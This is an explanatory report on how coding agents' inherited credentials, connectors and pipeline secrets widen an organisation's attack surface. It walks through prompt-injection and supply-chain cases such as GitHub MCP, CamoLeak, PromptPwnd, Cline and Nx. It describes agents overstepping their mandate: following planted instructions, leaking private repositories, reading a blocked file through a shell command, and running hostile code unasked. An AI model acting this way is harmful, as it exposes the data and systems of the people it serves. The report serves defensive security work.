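# How broad internal access for AI coding tools enlarges an organisation's attack surface

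## What can an AI coding tool reach inside an organisation?

An AI coding tool uses a large language model to help people write and maintain software. Early tools suggested the next few lines while a developer typed. Newer ones, called coding agents, take a task described in ordinary words, read the company's code, run commands, call other company systems and return a finished change. A coding agent needs access to do this work, and it usually gets that access from the developer who started it or from an account that several programs share.

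That access affects the organisation's attack surface, which is all the points where an unauthorised person could enter a system, influence it or take data from it. If only three engineers can open a file and one of them runs an agent, the agent can read the file too. Someone who gains influence over the agent could then reach the file without fooling any of the engineers.

### From suggested lines to actions

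In 2022, "Codex" referred to a language model trained on public code. Developers used it through OpenAI's programming interface or through Copilot, the coding assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex's risks. It reports that Codex worked best on problems that fitted into one function or module and struggled when a request spread over several.

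The hazards they listed suit a product that returns text: code with security holes, code that encodes social bias, and developers who trust the output so much that they stop checking it, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". In one entry, a programmer gives the model buggy code and gets more bugs back. The team graded this risk 2B, a level at which operations should stop until someone fixes the problem. They estimated that code scanners, targeted training and documentation would lower it one step, to a level at which upper management may accept or reject the risk. Harms of this sort depend on a person accepting a suggestion. No entry in the published list concerns a model that runs commands or holds a password, neither of which Codex did in 2022, but the list is only a selection and may leave out such hazards.

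Today's Codex is an agent and does both. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, groups it with Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and others as tools that can independently run shell commands, install software packages, use the network and send code to a shared repository. OWASP adds that many developers let their agents proceed without confirmation, but gives no number. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic makes Claude Code and published this figure in an article arguing for a different default.

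### One task, from request to proposed change

In a hypothetical example, a developer maintains a company's invoicing program, and a customer complains that its totals are one cent off. She pastes the complaint into a coding agent on her laptop and tells it to fix the bug and make the tests pass.

The model can open a file only through the program that surrounds it. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the program carries it out and returns the result as more text. The agent repeats this loop, perhaps dozens of times, until the model's output indicates that the task is complete.

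The agent first searches the repository, which holds the project's code and its history, and opens the files that deal with totals. OWASP points out that coding assistants send open files, project structure and terminal output to the model provider, and that this material may contain credentials or personal data. Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material and the model follows it as an instruction.

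Next the agent forms a plan. It identifies a likely cause of the bug, a function that rounds each line of an invoice before adding the lines up. Planning doesn't access anything outside the model, but the plan determines what the agent accesses next.

The tool's reach widens when it runs a test command. The command starts other programs, which start more, and unless something restricts them, they all have the permissions of the account that launched the command. The operating system checks which account owns a process, not whether a person or a model wrote the command.

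The agent also searches the company's issue tracker for similar complaints. It does this through a connector, a component that links an agent to another system. Many connectors follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The developer had not asked for this search and the fix does not depend on it, but the agent could run it because the connector was available.

Finally, the agent puts its edits on a separate branch (a parallel version of the code) and opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the branch and merge it. Some products build a check into this step. GitHub, for example, prevents a person who asked its Copilot cloud agent for a pull request from approving it. After the merge, the company's build pipeline automatically tests, packages and releases the code.

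### Permissions, effective authority and mandate

A permission is a rule that lets a specific identity perform an action on a resource, such as letting one developer push code to the invoicing repository. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and so lets the holder use that identity's permissions. Most systems accept a credential from anyone who presents it, so a copied key works as well as the original until it expires or someone revokes it.

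The standard rule for how many permissions a program should hold is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their main argument was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error, so the principle applies even where nobody expects an attack.

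A list of permissions does not fully show what a coding agent can do, because permissions combine. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause, given its tools, credentials, network reach and the limits actually enforced on it. For example, an agent that can read a confidential file cannot publish it without a way to send data out, but access to one web address that accepts uploads is enough. Write access can also have delayed effects. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to restricting Codex, warns that later tools or users may execute a script or build step that the agent has changed, and may do so outside the agent's sandbox, the environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. An agent with write access to a single folder may therefore cause effects well outside that folder.

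The mandate is what someone has authorised the agent to do for the current task. In the example, it is one sentence about a rounding bug. Permissions are rules that software enforces, but a mandate usually exists only as words in a chat window, so an agent can overstep it without breaking any permissions.

### Four routes to access

**The developer's logged-in machine.** An agent started on a laptop inherits the login of the person who started it. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer David Wiesen writes that Codex by default runs with a real user's permissions and can do everything that user can do until a sandbox restricts it. On a developer's laptop, that commonly includes the code of other projects, the SSH keys that log her in to servers and code hosts, and the saved logins of cloud providers' command-line tools. OWASP advises organisations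 to block agents from these places, and considers a compromised agent with full developer permissions as damaging as a compromised workstation. The organisation gave these permissions to the developer for her whole job, and she passed them to the agent by starting it, so it is hard to name anyone who granted the agent this access.

**A connector's token.** A connector gets a token from another service when a developer clicks "allow" on a consent screen or an administrator enables the connector for everyone. The token typically gives access to systems that hold more than code, such as issue trackers, documents, chat and databases. It also remains valid after the task that prompted the approval. Organisations can struggle to list the connectors in use. Anthropic cautions that a project's connector file does not list every MCP server a session can load, because users and plug-ins can add servers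 from elsewhere. It also says that it does not audit the security of the connectors in its own directory.

Limits on an agent's commands may not apply to its connectors. The profiles in OpenAI's guide govern commands on the local machine, while connectors and MCP servers have separate controls. So an agent whose commands have no network access may still be able to send text out through a chat connector. One of the separate controls, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, makes Codex ask for approval before any connector action labelled "destructive". This control depends on the connector's developer labelling actions correctly.

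**An agent in the build pipeline.** Many organisations automatically start an agent when someone opens a pull request, to review or repair the change. According to OWASP, such agents can access the organisation's secrets and deployment credentials and can write to the repository. This access comes from whoever maintains the pipeline's configuration and from the administrators who stored the secrets there. Nobody is present to approve actions during a run, so the maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent may do. Anthropic's Claude Code starts non-interactive runs in a mode that denies any action needing approval, unless the maintainer has supplied a rule or another mechanism that approves it.

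A **service account** is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. An administrator or a platform team creates it and decides what it may do. Suppose, for example, that an agent upgrades outdated software libraries overnight across 200 repositories. Over a month it needs to write to all 200, so its account has write permission for all of them every night, even on a night when it changes only one. A person's access comes up for review when she changes teams or leaves the company, but a program does neither. The account's key may also be stored where other agents can find it. OWASP lists "serviceAccountKey.json" among the files that developers should hide from AI tools. Coding tools read the disk directly, so they can see files excluded from version control, though many developers assume they can't. An agent running on a laptop with one developer's permissions can therefore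 find the key to an account with far more.

### What three products allow by default

Two settings determine what an agent can do on its own. One controls whether it must stop for approval, and the other controls what its actions can reach. In Anthropic's documentation, "permission modes" govern approval, while the sandbox and other forms of isolation govern reach. The leading products configure these settings quite differently.

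Codex runs in a sandbox by default on a developer's computer. According to OpenAI, the operating system blocks network access and lets Codex write only to the workspace, which means the current project folder and some temporary folders. Codex needs approval to go beyond either limit. It can read files almost anywhere, Wiesen writes, and OpenAI took extra steps to preserve this access on Windows. The Windows sandbox runs commands under a separate user account, which would normally be barred from the developer's profile folder, so the installation grants that account permission to read it.

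Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warns that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. That may be out of date, because by July 2026 OpenAI was documenting a custom profile, still in beta, that blocks reading outside the workspace except for the system files that common tools need. An organisation that wants this limit still has to write the profile itself and, given Duke's experience, would do well to test it. The cloud version of Codex has a stricter default for stored secrets, which are available while the environment is being prepared but which OpenAI removes before the agent starts work.

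In October 2025, Anthropic's *How we approach security* described Claude Code's default as strict read-only permissions, with a request to the user before each edit or command that needed more. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in place of the developer, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. More recent versions extend it to interactive terminal and editor sessions on every Anthropic plan.

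Neither default limits what the tool can reach. Anthropic warns that even when a developer reviews each action, a command she approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". A sandbox would prevent this, but the user or the organisation has to turn it on. It then confines a command's writing to the working folder and prompts the user when a command needs a new network domain. According to the University of Vermont's guide, the sandbox governs shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in file reader, which follows separate permission rules. The file reader can therefore still read a folder that an administrator has blocked only in the sandbox.

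GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on remote machines, so it starts without access to a developer's laptop or the keys on it. The agent is enabled by default on individual Pro plans, but an administrator must enable it on Business and Enterprise plans. It is then available in all repositories hosted on GitHub, except those belonging to managed user accounts and those where someone has explicitly disabled it. By default, a GitHub firewall limits the agent's internet access. GitHub says this is because the agent has access to code and other sensitive information, and could leak it by accident or because of malicious input. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how administrators can control the firewall centrally, but the initial setting leaves the choice to each repository, which may turn the firewall off.

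### The bug fix set against the session

Fixing the rounding bug requires access to one repository and one test command. The table continues the constructed example by comparing this access with what an unrestricted command could reach from the developer's session.

| Resource | Needed for the fix? | Reach of her session |
|---|---|---|
| Invoicing repository | Yes | Read, change, push |
| Test command | Yes | Run, along with any other command |
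| Issue tracker, through a connector | No, she pasted the complaint | Every project she can see |
| Thirty other repositories on her disk | No | Read and change |
| SSH key for the code host | Only to push one branch | Push to every repository her team maintains |
| Saved cloud login | No | Change the test database, read production logs |
| File holding a payment provider's key | No | Read and use the key |
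| Internal network | No | Every internal site her laptop can open |

She uses each of these things in an ordinary month, so an organisation that applied least privilege to her as a person could reasonably leave them all in place. The access is excessive only when measured against a single task.

How much of the table a tool can reach depends partly on the product's defaults. Under Codex's local defaults, commands could still read the thirty repositories, the SSH key and the payment key, but could not change the repositories or contact the code host, the cloud provider or the internal network without approval. Codex could still reach the issue tracker, because the connector has its own controls. In Claude Code with the sandbox off, a command could reach everything in the table if the developer or the reviewing model allowed it. If the developer gave the same task to Copilot's cloud agent,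 it would lose the access that depends on her laptop and could reach only the repository and whatever secrets and connectors an administrator had configured for it.

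## How can an outsider's text make use of the tool's permissions?

The developer with the rounding bug pasted a customer's complaint into her coding agent. The customer had no account on the company's systems, but his words were now in the same session as her SSH key, thirty repositories and a payment provider's key. If the complaint had included a request for the payment provider's key, a colleague reading it would probably have found the request odd and ignored it, but the agent might have treated it as part of the task.

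### Instructions and data in one stream

The program around a language model joins the vendor's instructions, the developer's request, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands into one long sequence of text. It can label the parts, but the labels do not force the model to treat them differently. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. Willison, a programmer, has collected dozens of examples of attacks that exploit this weakness.

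A coding agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because developers want it to follow many of them. For instance, a project's documentation explains how to run the tests, and a bug report may describe the fix that the maintainers want. An attacker's instruction can look much like these.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant only for data, such as a name. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to break its own rules. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is someone whose text the model reads on the user's behalf. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem of embarrassing chatbot replies. Models can respond differently each time, so a planted instruction may fail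 on one run and work on the next.

### The confused deputy

Getting a model to follow an instruction does little harm if the model can only write text, because the harm comes from the permissions of the agent around it. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy", from a short 1988 article, for a program that is led by someone with less authority into using its own authority for them.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the code-scanning company Semgrep, dates the episode to 1977. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and users could name a file where it would save debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to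 write in the directory that held the statistics file.

The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

No check had malfunctioned. The compiler had some authority from the user who ran it and some from Tymshare, and it could not indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy observed that the code for saving debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

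Tymshare's first fix let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the scheme grew complicated. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that both identify a file and authorise its use. Users would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because they would not have one.

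A coding agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's code fixed what it would do, and the user supplied only a file name. An agent chooses its actions based on the text it reads, so an outsider who influences that text can affect both the action and its target. The agent may also have permissions from several sources, such as the developer's login, a connector's token and a build pipeline's secrets.

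### The three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and has some way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it entirely, because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably. Removing any one of the three stops the theft, even if the model follows instructions planted in the text.

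All three may be present in the invoicing example. The laptop holds private data, an outsider wrote the complaint, and the issue-tracker connector could send text where the customer might read it. Each has an ordinary purpose, so a developer could end up with all three without noticing. Willison partly blames MCP for encouraging users to combine tools from different suppliers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea, with credit to Willison, into a rule for people who design agents. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

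- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change the agent makes. An outsider who wants to delete a branch or tamper with a release does not need to send data out.

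One of Meta's hypothetical examples is an internal coding agent that works on production systems. Because the agent needs sensitive access and the ability to make changes, Meta would restrict what it reads. A filter would exclude untrusted material using records of who wrote each piece of data, and people would review anything it had wrongly excluded. Under this design, the invoicing agent could not read the customer's complaint until someone had cleared it. Meta also warns that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

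Finding every way a coding tool can leak data is difficult. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to collect cloud keys from the developer's project. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to the file containing the keys, so the agent read it with a shell command. By default, the tool's browser could visit only listed sites, but the list included a service that lets anyone create a web address and see what is sent to it.

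PromptArmor found a similar gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, in January 2026. Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. An attacker could supply a key to their own Anthropic account and have the agent upload the victim's files to that account. A list of approved domains offers little protection when an attacker can open an account at one of them.

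### One token for public and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how one connector can supply all three conditions. The company, which sells security tools for agents, tested GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent read and change a user's repositories. Its researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones containing personal information. Anyone on GitHub could post an issue in the public repository, and the researchers posted one with a planted instruction.

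The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public repository. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. This was a demonstration on the researchers' own repositories, and Invariant reported no theft from anyone else.

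The agent used the owner's access to read private repositories. It had that access because the connector's token covered the whole account, and nothing in the session separated public repositories from private ones. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, the attack needed no bug in the server. Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone.

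A token limited to the public repository would have changed the outcome, even if the model had followed the planted instruction just as readily:

| Event | Token for the whole account | Token for the public repository only |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks about open issues | The agent reads the planted issue | The agent reads the planted issue |
| The agent requests private repositories | GitHub supplies their contents | GitHub refuses |
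| The agent opens a public pull request | It can contain private code and personal details | It can contain only what the session holds from other sources |
| Remaining risk | Theft, and unwanted changes in any repository the token can write to | Unwanted changes in the public repository |

The narrower token removes access to the private data and leaves the other two conditions in place. It works only if the agent can't reach the same data another way, such as by opening a copy of a private repository on the laptop.

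Invariant recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, but considers fixed token permissions too rigid for some work. It suggests a rule, enforced while the agent runs, that limits each session to one repository. The agent could then switch from a private repository to a public one by starting a new session, without needing a new token. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. Neither method suits a task that needs a public and a private repository together.

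By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool use, which gave the owner a chance to stop the attack. Invariant says many users choose "always allow" instead. This creates a standing approval, a saved rule that lets an agent repeat a type of action without asking again. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would avoid the problem, but that the researchers doubted many users would keep it up.

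### Copilot Chat and the asking user's permissions

The owner in Invariant's demonstration had chosen to connect an outside agent to GitHub, whereas Copilot Chat is built into GitHub. It answers questions about code with the permissions of whoever asks, so a developer can get answers about private repositories without setting up a token.

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the security company Legit Security, found that GitHub Copilot's access to private repositories exposed them to outsiders. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that he put instructions for Copilot in the description of a pull request, inside a comment that GitHub hides from readers. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, the hidden instructions entered that user's session. Copilot then searched private repositories that the user could read but Mayraz could not.

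Mayraz still needed a way to send the stolen text to himself, because GitHub's web pages block images from most outside sites. But GitHub loads some outside images through its own relay service so that project pages can display them. He got Copilot to write the stolen text as a series of invisible images, one for each character. As the victim's browser loaded them through the relay, the requests reached his server in order. In his demonstrations, he recovered the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project and had Copilot search the victim's code for cloud keys.

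Underhill (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft*, gives the flaw a score of 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. Neither account reports that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. GitHub told Legit Security that it had fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025, and Legit Security published its findings that October.

Mayraz's attack used the asking user's right to read private code. Nothing prevented text written by someone without that right from making use of it. GitHub's fix was to stop Copilot Chat from displaying images at all, which closed the route he had used to get data out. The fix did not address whose permissions Copilot uses or whether it can tell a stranger's instructions from the user's. Willison says vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the route by which data leaves. This is sensible, since the theft fails without such a route, but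 the next researcher may find another one.

### Public issues in the build pipeline

A chat assistant runs only when someone asks it a question. Many projects also run an agent in the build pipeline whenever an outsider posts an issue. The agent's main task is to read this untrusted text so that it can label the issue, look for duplicates or draft a reply.

Rein Daelman of Aikido, a company that sells security scanners, described the resulting weakness in *PromptPwnd* in December 2025. Daelman tested a workflow (an automated series of steps) from the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The workflow used a Gemini model to sort new issues, and it held a key to Google's AI service, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could read and change issues and pull requests.

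The maintainers had restricted the agent to four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited and commented on issues. Daelman's planted issue led the agent to use one of these commands to write its credentials into the issue's public text, even though none of the four sounds dangerous for an agent that sorts issues. He worked on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so this too was a demonstration, although Aikido calls it a "real-world" one.

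Here the agent used the workflow's own permissions. Neither the person who filed the issue nor a developer had granted them for that run. Nothing separated an outsider's text from the workflow's secrets. Google fixed the Gemini CLI workflow within four days of Aikido's report. By Aikido's own count, the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, though the firm does not name them.

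According to Daelman, the pipeline versions of Claude Code and Codex by default run only when triggered by someone with write access to the repository, but maintainers can change one setting to let anyone trigger them. In Aikido's tests of Claude Code with that setting, an attacker who could trigger the workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. Codex had a further safeguard, which maintainers would also have to misconfigure. An agent that sorts public issues has to serve people without write access, so maintainers who use one have a reason to relax the check.

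Eight months later, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed at the Black Hat conference that the vendors' own repositories still had problems of this kind. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged extracted pipeline secrets from repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the agents in their default configurations. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* gives the details for each product:

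- **Claude Code.** An issue with hidden instructions could run code on the machine that executed the workflow, exposing tokens and letting an attacker modify the repository. A later flaw allowed an attacker to take data out by encoding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
- **Gemini CLI.** An attacker could obtain credentials from the process that had started the agent. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.
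- **Codex.** A workflow that looked for duplicate issues ran the agent more than once. An attacker could have the earlier run leave a file that influenced the later one.

These flaws involved the safeguards around the model as well as the model's susceptibility to malicious instructions. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* reports that Gemini CLI executed code before its sandbox had started, and that data left Claude Code through a domain on its approved list. The Codex workflow did not clear what an untrusted run had written before a later run read it. A maintainer who had configured a sandbox or a list of approved domains could therefore have wrongly believed that it was an effective boundary.

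According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, all three vendors released mitigations, and Anthropic issued several patches. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Google had changed Gemini CLI in version 0.39.1 so that a maintainer's list of allowed commands also applies in the mode that runs commands without confirmation. Google warned that some workflows might fail silently until their maintainers updated the lists. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, and a vendor's patch may not fix these if the maintainer has granted too much access. PointGuard AI, which sells security products, says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its findings.

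At least one real attack probably began this way. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added an issue-sorting workflow that ran Claude with broad privileges. Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could use the workflow to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. Cline removed it within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on 9 February 2026, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, by the security vendor grith. Someone still published an unauthorised release on 17 February.

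*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's proof of concept before Khan published it and used it to steal the pipeline's secrets. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that the exact method of theft has not been publicly confirmed. The unauthorised release certainly happened, and prompt injection is the best-supported explanation of how the attacker obtained the means to publish it.

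### A security review that runs the attacker's program

Even if an organisation keeps outsiders off its issue tracker, its agents may still read outsiders' code, because most software depends on libraries that other people maintain. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the rush to deploy AI, tested this route in mid-2026 in an exploit brief whose published files are named "Friendly Fire".

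The AI Now Institute took a copy of geopy, a library for looking up geographic locations, and added a hostile program along with files that made the program look like a security checker. The documentation recommended running the checker. When a user asked for security testing on the library, Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its equivalent, "auto-review", ran the hostile program without asking the user.

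The researchers designed the attack only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked with Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified the added files as not part of the original library but ran the program anyway. The attack used the agent's general permission to run commands as the user, and no boundary separated examining untrusted code from executing it. The demonstration ended once the program had run, without stealing data or escaping from a sandbox. The researchers say they repeated it "numerous times" but give no success rate.

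The institute advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. This is stricter than Meta's rule, which allows an agent to have two of the rule's three properties at once. The advice is for organisations with safety-critical operations. Ordinary software companies that followed it would lose much of what they buy coding agents for, including upgrading libraries and fixing bugs that customers report.

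### If the developer already had the access

One response to these cases is that the agent adds no new permissions, because the developer could already read the private repositories that her agent can read. A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* made a version of this argument about Invariant's finding, writing that anyone who gives a model a credential should assume the model can do whatever the credential allows. The commenter suggested using a token limited to a single repository.

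The argument is correct about the number of permissions in the GitHub MCP and CamoLeak cases. Limiting the agent's permissions is also a useful remedy, because an outsider cannot use a permission that the agent lacks. People can be deceived too. A hurried developer might have run the fake security checker in geopy, since the project's own documentation recommended it, but the AI Now Institute did not test how many developers would have.

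An attack surface includes the points at which an outsider can influence how someone uses a permission, and an AI coding agent adds more of them. Before Copilot Chat, a hidden comment in a pull request did nothing, because no reader could see it and no program would act on it. Afterwards, it could make the assistant search the private code of anyone who asked about that pull request. Developers' permissions stayed the same, but anyone whose text their assistant read could now make use of them.

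Hardy's compiler is a close parallel. It held only the authority Tymshare had chosen to give it, and the billing records were still lost. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions someone has authorised. In Invariant's demonstration, the agent had been asked to look at some public issues, but GitHub could check only the token.

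Agents in build pipelines get their credentials from the workflow, and installing one can add to the permissions an organisation has already granted. Maintainers who install an agent to sort issues may be giving it access that no earlier issue-sorting program had. A maintainer who read issues in a browser, for example, did not need a cloud token.

### Measured success rates

The risk from these additional routes depends partly on how often models follow planted instructions. The latest figures come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs and published with its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July. According to the passage Willison quotes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus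 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This is a strong result, but the success rate in real use could be higher than the zero measured in the test. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an outsider who made 200 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The test attempts were probably not independent, since there were ten times as many attempts as scenarios. Treating each scenario as a single observation raises the upper limit to about 4%. Both limits assume that real attackers would use methods like those in the test, but a real attacker can keep revising an attack until it works.

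The AI Now Institute's results give a reason for caution. Its attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which is one of the three models with a perfect record in the Trajectory Labs test. Anthropic may have improved Claude Code before that test, since the institute used versions from no later than early July, or the test's 72 scenarios may have included nothing similar.

Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He gave a counterexample that resembles the institute's attack, in which a library's test instructions could tell the agent to download a malicious package first. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and he planned to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

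## What does an attacker gain by compromising the tool or its credentials?

Even if the model never followed a planted instruction, the program it runs in would still hold credentials. An attacker who takes over the program, replaces one of its add-ons or copies one of its keys gets the associated permissions without having to manipulate the model. Prompt-injection tests such as Trajectory Labs' do not measure this risk.

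Such an attack can start in several places. A developer may install a poisoned extension or package, which is a genuine product with malicious code added. Malware on the developer's machine may start a coding agent already installed there and give it instructions. Or someone may break into the company that supplies the tool and steal the keys that customers have stored with it. Some incidents combine these methods.

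Developers' machines were attractive targets before coding agents existed. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges and a lot of freedom, and that they bring outside components straight into production systems. Malicious code that gets in at this stage can therefore spread widely.

### One employee's machine and 3,800 repositories

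On 18 May 2026, GitHub found that someone had compromised an employee's device through a poisoned extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Alexis Wales, GitHub's chief information security officer, wrote in GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) that the attacker had copied only GitHub's internal repositories. The attacker claimed about 3,800 of them, which she called "directionally consistent" with the investigation. Some held excerpts from customers' support conversations, but GitHub had no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' repositories.

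Wales's post does not name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies it as version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, an add-on for Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. According to ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension*, Nx Console had 2.2 million installs, and the malicious version silently collected credentials when a developer opened a project. That version was gone from Microsoft's extension marketplace within 18 minutes and from a second directory, Open VSX, within 36, but this was long enough for editors that update extensions automatically to install it.

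The attackers had reached Nx through an earlier theft. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that they compromised an Nx developer's machine after an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Compromising that machine gave them the means to publish an extension, which they used to compromise a machine at GitHub.

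A group called TeamPCP claimed the theft and, as ITPro reports, offered to sell the data for $50,000. GitHub spent two days replacing its most important secrets. As a precaution, it also replaced the key that proves updates to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version customers run themselves, come from GitHub. Every administrator of that product then had to install the new key before applying further updates.

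The theft shows that compromising one developer's machine can expose thousands of repositories. None of these accounts mentions the involvement of an AI tool, so the theft is not evidence that coding agents make such attacks more likely or more damaging. As of its 26 May update, GitHub had not explained how the attacker got from the device to the repositories. The employee may have had routine access to all of them, or the attacker may have found further credentials.

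The attacker could also have stolen the saved login of any coding agent on that machine. Corgea, a security vendor, lists Claude Code credentials among those at risk from the malicious release, along with cloud keys, SSH keys and a password manager. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told affected organisations to replace their cloud, GitHub and npm credentials (npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages). An organisation that replaced only those credentials could leave its AI tools' keys valid.

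### Malware that calls the agent

A different attack on Nx nine months earlier did involve AI tools. *S1ngularity*, by Juri Strumpflohner of Nx, describes how attackers used a stolen publishing token on 26 August 2025 to release malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. The packages stayed available for four hours. When someone installed one, a script searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use the AI tools it found there, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository.

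Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) identify the AI command-line tools used in the Nx attack as Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. In *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, written for the security company Socket, they call it one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to use such tools for reconnaissance and theft.

The script already ran under the developer's account, so it did not need an agent to read her files. An agent could still help by recognising valuable files that the attacker had not thought to list. Strumpflohner says only that the packages "attempted" to use the tools, so it is unclear how much of the stolen data the agents found.

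This kind of attack can fail if the model refuses the malware's request. But refusing may be harder than in a prompt-injection attack, because the malware starts the agent just as the developer would, and its request arrives where the developer's requests normally do. A model trained to distrust web pages and bug reports has less reason to distrust someone who appears to be its user.

The attack continued after the packages were removed. *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a timeline by the security vendor Safety, records a second wave on 28 August. The attackers used GitHub tokens from the first wave to log in to victims' accounts and make some of their private repositories public.

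A month before the Nx attack, an attacker put malicious code into an official release of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the build automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

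According to Mend.io's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the added code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent on the user's machine. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) adds that the commands were intended to delete users' files and cloud resources. Such commands would have had what they needed in the invoicing developer's session, which included her files and a saved cloud login.

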